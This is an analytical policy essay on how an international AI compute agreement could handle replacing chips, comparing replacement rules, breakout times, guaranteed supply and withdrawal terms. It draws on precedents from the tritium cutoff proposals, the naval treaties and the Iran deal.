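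### Objections to the tritium cutoff

The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists, which wanted to ban plutonium production, opposed the tritium cutoff because it might not affect both countries' weapons equally. SIPRI's newer version of the proposal assumes that decay would reduce every country's arsenal "on an identical basis". Tritium decays at the same rate everywhere, but arsenals would not necessarily shrink at the same rate. A country with a third more tritium than it needed could maintain its whole arsenal for about five years, while a country with no reserve would have to start retiring warheads at once. A country whose warheads used less tritium would also have an advantage.

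Weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory pointed out that a country could design warheads that needed little or no tritium, or secretly make small amounts in the reactors of power stations or ships. Linton Brooks, who worked on arms control at the White House, called the proposal "a technical solution to a political problem". He had a point, since either government could restart production if it no longer wanted to disarm.

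From 1957 to 1970 the United States proposed that both sides stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union refused because the Americans had a much larger stockpile and would have kept their lead. China might now object to freezing chip stocks for the same reason.

### What happened to the tritium supply

The two governments never agreed to a cutoff, and the expected American tritium shortage never came. In 1988 some US officials warned that supplies could run short by the following summer. The Los Angeles Times' *Official Calls Tritium Supply Stretchable* reported that the Energy Department could stretch them at least to the end of 1989. By February 1989 the department thought it could avoid a crisis until late 1990.

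In *Awash in Tritium*, Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991) estimated that the United States could manage until about 2000 without making more tritium, because it could reuse the tritium from old warheads it was retiring. They estimated that the supply would last until 2014 if a second arms treaty cut the arsenal to 4,000 warheads by 2010. They accused the Energy Department of exaggerating the need for new production by inventing a requirement for a five-year reserve.

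The department's plans shrank. As late as 1990, the government wanted to restart all three reactors and build two more for over $8 billion. By March 1993, it had mothballed the last of the three, according to The Washington Post's *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (1993). The United States resumed producing tritium in 2003, after a 15-year gap, using a commercial power reactor in Tennessee.

Cuts in warheads prevented a shortage of tritium, though Mark had expected the shortage to come first and force the cuts. The planned reduction from 23,400 warheads in 1987 to about 12,000 in 2000 averaged 5 percent a year, almost exactly the rate at which tritium decays. Reaching 4,000 by 2010 would have required average cuts of more than 7 percent a year from 1987.

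This is also why it did little harm that Russia could still make tritium while the United States couldn't. The United States didn't need to make any, and it had other options if the cuts stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* mentions supplies from Britain, France or Canada, and the government had an emergency plan to use ordinary power reactors.

Researchers have continued to propose controls on tritium. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed combining a tritium cutoff with one for other weapons materials and adding controls on civilian production. Rahman (2026), in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, argues for including tritium in the inspection of future disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has accepted a cutoff.

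### Where the parallels hold for chips

The naval treaties are a good precedent for limiting a total and letting each country choose how to use it. Britain exchanged four old battleships for two new ones, much as a country in the earlier example could trade 100,000 old chips for about 13,000 new ones under a cap on total speed. Tonnage was a weaker measure than speed because a new ship could be much better than an old one of the same weight. It was more like a data center's power supply, which also limits the size of a fleet of chips but not how much the fleet gets out of each unit.

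The treaties' waiting period for replacements wouldn't work for chips. A battleship lasted about 20 years, while a new generation of chips arrives about every two years. If chips kept improving by 50 percent a year, a replacement after 20 years would be more than 3,000 times as fast as the original. A much shorter wait wouldn't solve the problem either, since Country A tripled its computing power in five years by replacing only a fifth of its chips each year.

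Chips are also easier to improve without anyone noticing. Replacing a battleship's engines took months or years in a dockyard, while new software alone may improve chips.

An AI agreement would also need shorter notice periods. Japan's first new battleship took four years to build, so two years' notice gave the other navies plenty of time to respond. Finke recommends four months for AI, based on the fastest construction of a large data center so far. That would still be useful against Country A, which at signature would need 4.9 months to train the forbidden system. If A waited until its notice expired before starting, the others would have almost nine months to respond before it finished.

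The Iran deal is the closest precedent for replacing failed chips. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has failed and monitor a store of spares, and a replacement of the same model is no faster than the original. But manufacturers stop making each model after a few years, so a country would need to set aside spares early, and it could also use them in a breakout. Iran had more than twice as many centrifuges in storage as it was using to enrich uranium. A chip reserve could be much smaller, since if 1 percent of chips failed each year, a country would need spares for only about a tenth of its fleet over ten years.

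A country could also legally build up a rough equivalent of Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium by training models up to the permitted limit and saving them, along with the data for the next stage. It could then start its breakout from the best of those models, so its breakout time would be shorter than an estimate based only on its number of chips.

Tritium decay is a poor model for chip failure, although the rates can be similar. If 5 percent of a country's chips failed each year, half would be gone in about 13.5 years, which is close to tritium's half-life. At 1 percent a year, it would take 69 years. But a government can make its chips last longer by running them gently, leaving some switched off or finding spare parts, while nobody can slow radioactive decay. Secretly storing tritium achieves little because it keeps decaying, whereas hidden chips may still work years later. An agreement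 therefore couldn't rely on chip failures to disarm a country by a given date.

A country can go a long time without a supplier if its needs fall as fast as its stock. The United States did this with tritium, needing less each year because it wanted fewer warheads. For a country that could get no new chips, algorithmic progress would reduce the number it needed.

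## Rules for replacing chips under a cap

The naval treaties fixed which ships a country could replace and when. Proposals for AI agreements are much less specific about replacing chips. The most complete published proposal, the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, covers the pace of replacement in one short paragraph and leaves the numbers to later negotiation.

### What the draft agreement settles

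Article VI lets the agreement's executive council limit annual production of AI chips. Any limit should leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses, but not to stockpile chips that would shorten a party's breakout time after withdrawal. The draft gives no replacement rate. It also leaves open whether the limit would apply to the number of chips or their total speed, and how the parties would divide it.

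The American and Chinese vetoes on the council make these gaps more serious. No limit would exist until both governments agreed to one, so either could block it if it gained from unlimited production.

Under other provisions, inspectors would follow each chip from the factories that make its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data center. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval.

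Article V treats a broken, surplus or retired chip as working until inspectors have certified its destruction. Under a stock cap, a party would therefore have to destroy an old chip before installing a new one, so it would gain nothing by reporting a working chip as dead and keeping it. But the article also bans salvaging parts from these chips without permission. A country with no supplier would need those parts, so B's fleet would shrink faster than A's under the ban. A party would also have to give notice and get approval both to send a chip abroad for repair and to bring it back. A standing permission for supervised repairs would ease both problems.

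The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Parties could normally sell each other chips, subject to tracking, but the council would have to approve each equipment sale unanimously. Scher and colleagues reason that chips typically last only a few years, while a factory keeps producing them. They worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. They are right about factories, but most chips sold today would probably still work in five years and could contribute to a breakout.

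Article VIII would restrict research on faster chips and better ways to make them, but parties could still upgrade to the best chips already on sale. Suppose A starts with chips as fast as an H100 and replaces a fifth of them each year with chips 2.5 times as fast, about the speed of NVIDIA's GB300. After five years, A has the equivalent of 4.9 million H100s. It would have had 6.1 million if designs had kept improving by 40 percent a year, so the restriction prevents only a little over a quarter of the growth.

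### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used, published Plan A in July 2026. Its *AI 2040* recommends the plan as a way for the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would let computing power keep growing under joint control.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, describes a system in which factories would sell only to licensed customers and inspectors from both countries would check where new chips went. The two governments would also trace existing chips, partly through manufacturers' sales records, and move them to data centers that the other side could audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and estimate that a secret program using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Aging would shrink such a program,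 because nobody could send a hidden chip back to its manufacturer for repair. At 5 percent annual attrition, 40 percent of the hidden chips would be dead after ten years.

The monitoring looks affordable. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the cost of the initial equipment at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data center at 0.1 to 1 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computing power falls by about 30 percent a year.

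The plan would greatly reduce the United States' lead over China. According to figures that Forethought cites, the United States would hold 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal and China 8 percent. By 2040 the United States would hold 35 percent, China 20 percent, and the rest of the world 45 percent. If breakout time depended only on computing power, China's would fall from ten times as long as the United States' to 1.75 times as long. Both governments could foresee this shift, and this time the leading country, the United States, would have the stronger reason to break out early.

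Plan A would make the growth reversible. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in a country such as Mongolia, and China would put nearly all of its own in a country such as Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. Each country would keep a reserve out of the other's reach, equal to its computing power before the deal. If the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed the new chips, the ratio would return to ten to one.

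Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the destruction. If the United States cheated, China could respond by destroying the new American chips, but it would lose its own new chips and fall from about half the American level to a tenth. It might prefer to keep its chips and race. The age of the reserves is another problem. If they consisted of the original chips, those chips would be around ten years old by 2040, older than any GPUs the big cloud companies have kept in service so far.

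Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as relative power changes. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, accepts part of this and ranks a breakdown of the deal as a bigger risk than a secret project. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of computing power heavily and let algorithms advance slowly, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. There would then be few new chips, so the rule for dividing them would matter more.

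### Five rules compared

A replacement rule could ban new chips, allow one for every chip removed, or cap total speed. It could also require all parties to shrink at the same rate, or guarantee new chips to countries that can't make them. The table applies these rules to A, which starts with the equivalent of two million H100s, and B, which starts with half a million. A can get its chips repaired and loses 1 percent of them a year, while B can't and loses 5 percent. New chips get 40 percent faster each year, and the forbidden system still takes 10²⁸ operations. When the agreement is signed, A needs 4.9 months to break out and B needs 19.5, a ratio of 4.

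| Replacement rule | A's breakout time after five years | B's breakout time after five years | B's time ÷ A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 5.1 months | 25.2 months | 4.9 |
| One for one by count, a fifth of the fleet each year | 1.6 months | 25.2 months | 16 |
| One for one by count, failed chips only | 4.4 months | 25.2 months | 5.7 |
| Up to the original total speed | 4.9 months | 25.2 months | 5.2 |
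| Equal proportional reductions | 6.3 months | 25.2 months | 4.0 |
| Original total speed, with guaranteed supply to B | 4.9 months | 19.5 months | 4.0 |

**No replacement.** A ban on replacing chips is the easiest rule to check, because any newly installed chip is a violation. Inspectors would also have to confirm that chip factories had closed or switched to other products. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by allowing inspections of former missile factories for 13 years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a factory and x-ray some of them. Scher and colleagues would consider banning chip production if nobody could track new chips reliably, but a ban would also prevent all permitted uses of those chips.

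Under **one-for-one replacement by count**, inspectors would match each new chip's serial number to a certificate for a destroyed chip. This rule is simple and suits chip companies, but it lets A's breakout time fall to 1.6 months. Allowing replacement only after a failure prevents most of this harm, but it rewards A for breaking its own chips, since by the fifth year a replacement is more than five times as fast as the original. If A reported that 10 percent of its chips failed each year instead of 1 percent, the ratio would reach 10 instead of 5.7. Inspectors would therefore have to find out why chips failed.

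**Up to a fixed total speed.** This rule lets A modernize without gaining computing power. Inspectors would test a sample of new chips at the factory to confirm their speed, then check the model and serial number of each chip at installation. A would also have to destroy old chips before installing new ones. If it instead had 18 months to scrap them, as navies had for battleships, and replaced a fifth of its computing power each year, it could hold 30 percent more than its limit and break out in 3.8 months.

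Inspectors will find it harder to confirm the destruction of a dead chip than of a working one. They can run a working chip to check what it is, but a dead one might be a damaged case with worthless silicon inside, handed over while the real chip stays in use. Inspectors could x-ray the chips or open a random sample. The draft leaves the approved methods to an annex.

**Equal proportional reductions.** Each party would have to cut its computing power by the same percentage as the party losing it fastest. Since B loses 5 percent a year, A would have to destroy working chips to match. Over five years A would destroy the equivalent of about 360,000 H100s, which would have cost about $11 billion new in 2025. The ratio would stay at 4 and both breakout times would lengthen. B would gain little by exaggerating its failures, because it would have to hand over every supposedly dead chip for destruction.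 But A's companies would lose valuable hardware because B's was wearing out, and A's government would find that hard to defend.

Large cuts would also make hidden chips more important. If A concealed 1.5 percent of its original fleet, the share that Plan A expects to be missed, it would have the equivalent of 30,000 hidden H100s. After a 90 percent cut in its declared fleet, those would add 15 percent to its computing power.

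### Guaranteed supply for countries without factories

B would not need many chips to replace a loss of 5 percent a year. It would need the equivalent of 25,000 H100s annually, or about 18,000 chips in the first year but only 4,600 in the fifth, because later chips are faster. The total over five years is about 51,000 chips, less than a tenth of the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November.

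The drawback for A is that B's breakout time stays at 19.5 months instead of lengthening to 25.2. A might still accept this if B would otherwise refuse to sign. Spare parts and repairs could achieve much of the same effect. If they reduced B's failure rate to A's 1 percent, then after five years without new chips B would need 20.5 months to break out, and the ratio would be 4.2. This assumes that B's chips fail faster for lack of repairs.

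B should probably receive a few fast chips instead of many old ones. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues that US export rules should protect America's lead in total computing power instead of keeping China's chips a generation behind. The same approach would suit an agreement that caps total speed. New chips also use less electricity, and their manufacturers will support them for longer.

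Inspectors would record each new chip at the factory, seal the shipment, check it on arrival, and then confirm that B had destroyed the chips being replaced. Under the draft, the sender and recipient would arrange the route and custody with the agreement's technical body.

A promise of supply is useful only if the supplier keeps it and the recipient trusts the chips. Neither condition held for NVIDIA's H20. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025, and NVIDIA wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would allow sales again, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns. NVIDIA sold none after the reversal and stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. B would have more reason to distrust chips that came with monitoring devices, and would want its own engineers to examine those devices first.

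**Shared factories.** A would find it harder to cut B off from a factory that B partly owned. But in a crisis, A could seize the factory if it were in A, and B could use it for a breakout if it were in B. A factory that made only B's replacements, about 2,100 H100-equivalents a month, would shorten B's breakout time by less than a month. But a modern chip factory would probably be too expensive to run for so few chips, so it would also make other products and could switch to accelerators later. A factory that could make 100,000 H100-equivalents a month would halve B's breakout time. The draft would let the United States or China block the transfer of equipment for such a factory.

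**Reserves in third countries.** B could buy spares in advance and store them in a country that neither party controlled. Inspectors would release one spare each time they certified that a failed chip had been destroyed. Ten years of spares would equal half of B's fleet at 5 percent annual attrition, or a tenth at 1 percent. A would want the larger reserve kept abroad because keeping it at home would cut B's breakout time from 19.5 months to 13 months plus the time needed to install the chips.

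The host would have to resist pressure from A to withhold the chips and from B to release them early, and few countries could do both. Friedman warns that placing AI infrastructure in third countries may invite seizure or a preemptive attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that investing in AI infrastructure abroad can create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse. Boxed spares are less of a risk than working data centers, because B could lose them without losing any computing power it was already using. Splitting them among several hosts would reduce the risk further.

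**Chips that need renewed licenses.** A could supply chips that stop working unless their license is renewed. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which several parties must approve each renewal. The license would have to expire before its holder could finish a breakout. A yearly license would be short enough for B, but A could finish a breakout in 4.9 months, so it would have to renew about every four months.

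Licenses could leave B more dependent on A than an ordinary supply contract would, because A could disable chips it had already delivered. If B had replaced only failed chips, its breakout after a shutdown in five years would take 25.2 months, as long as it would have taken without any supply. If B had replaced a fifth of its computing power each year, less than a tenth of that power would come from its original chips, so its breakout after the shutdown would take about 17 years.

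B would be safer if the chips kept running unless several parties voted to stop them. A couldn't shut B down alone, but it would also need the others' help to stop a breakout by B. Some compromise of this kind is probably unavoidable, since the same switch stops both legitimate users and violators.

The technology also isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable state, and they think retrofitting existing chips might then take another one or two. Until they were retrofitted, a country's oldest chips would be the ones no rival could switch off, which would give it a reason to keep them working.

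B would do best with a cap on total speed, access to repairs, and a modest reserve of ordinary chips delivered before the agreement takes effect. A reserve equal to a tenth of B's fleet would shorten B's breakout time by less than two months, and B would not have to rely on A's goodwill each year.

### The objection from industrial capacity

The National Institute for Public Policy argued in July that the real contest in AI is between industrial bases, so the number of chips is the wrong thing to measure. A country with more factories, engineers and electricity could overtake its rival soon after an agreement collapsed, even if both had started with the same number of chips.

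The objection is strongest for a country with few chips, because a country with a large fleet could finish a breakout before its factories added much to it.

An agreement can also limit production, as Article VI would allow. The limit could be very low if new chips were made only to replace failed ones. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so their owners would need about 200,000 replacements a year at 1 percent annual attrition, and about a million at 5 percent. By comparison, McGuire expected NVIDIA alone to make 6.75 million chips in 2026.

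But a limit on output would leave most of that capacity idle or making other products, and a government that broke out of the agreement could switch it back to AI chips. The same processes make phone chips, so closing the factories would cause far more economic damage than limiting accelerators. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors oversee the closure or conversion of any monitored factory, after which monitoring would end. That seems too early for a plant that could be converted back.

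Limiting high-bandwidth memory would probably do less harm, because few products other than AI accelerators and supercomputers need it. A shortage of it was enough to hold back Huawei in 2025. A limit wouldn't stop accelerators that use ordinary graphics memory, but those are usually worse at training large models.

The institute's argument is therefore a good reason to include factories and memory in an agreement, along with chips. Counting chips is still useful, because chips are what a country can use on the first day of a breakout.

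### Leaving the agreement

The draft would require a party to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, the party would have to send its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the executive council approved, or make them permanently unusable. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for the removal terms.

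Finke recommends four months' notice, which is closer to the period in the chemical weapons treaty. The protection a notice period gives depends on the replacement rule. If A kept its chips, four months' notice under a cap on total speed would give the others almost nine months before A finished a breakout. After five years of one-for-one replacement, the same notice would give them only 5.6 months. Restoring the lost time would take more than seven months' notice, so an agreement that allowed upgrades would need to lengthen the notice period as fleets improved.

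Removing the chips would give the other parties much more time than either notice period, but it would affect the parties unequally. A country like B would give up a fleet that it couldn't rebuild. China would also lose most of its chip industry, because it is on Chinese territory. The United States would lose its factories in Arizona, but it gets most of its chips from Taiwan and South Korea, so suppliers there would have to refuse to sell to it after it left. The draft includes a presumption against sales to countries outside the agreement. It also suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without being a party, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

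A government determined to leave might refuse to hand over anything. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. The draft relies on the threat of sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. Removal would then depend less on the departing government's cooperation, but each government would have to accept that its rival could shut down its data centers at any time.

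If A withdrew, any supply it had guaranteed to B would also end, so the agreement could release the reserve held abroad for B as soon as A gave notice. With the larger reserve installed, B would need 13 months to break out instead of 19.5. It would still finish well after A, but A would have less to gain by leaving.
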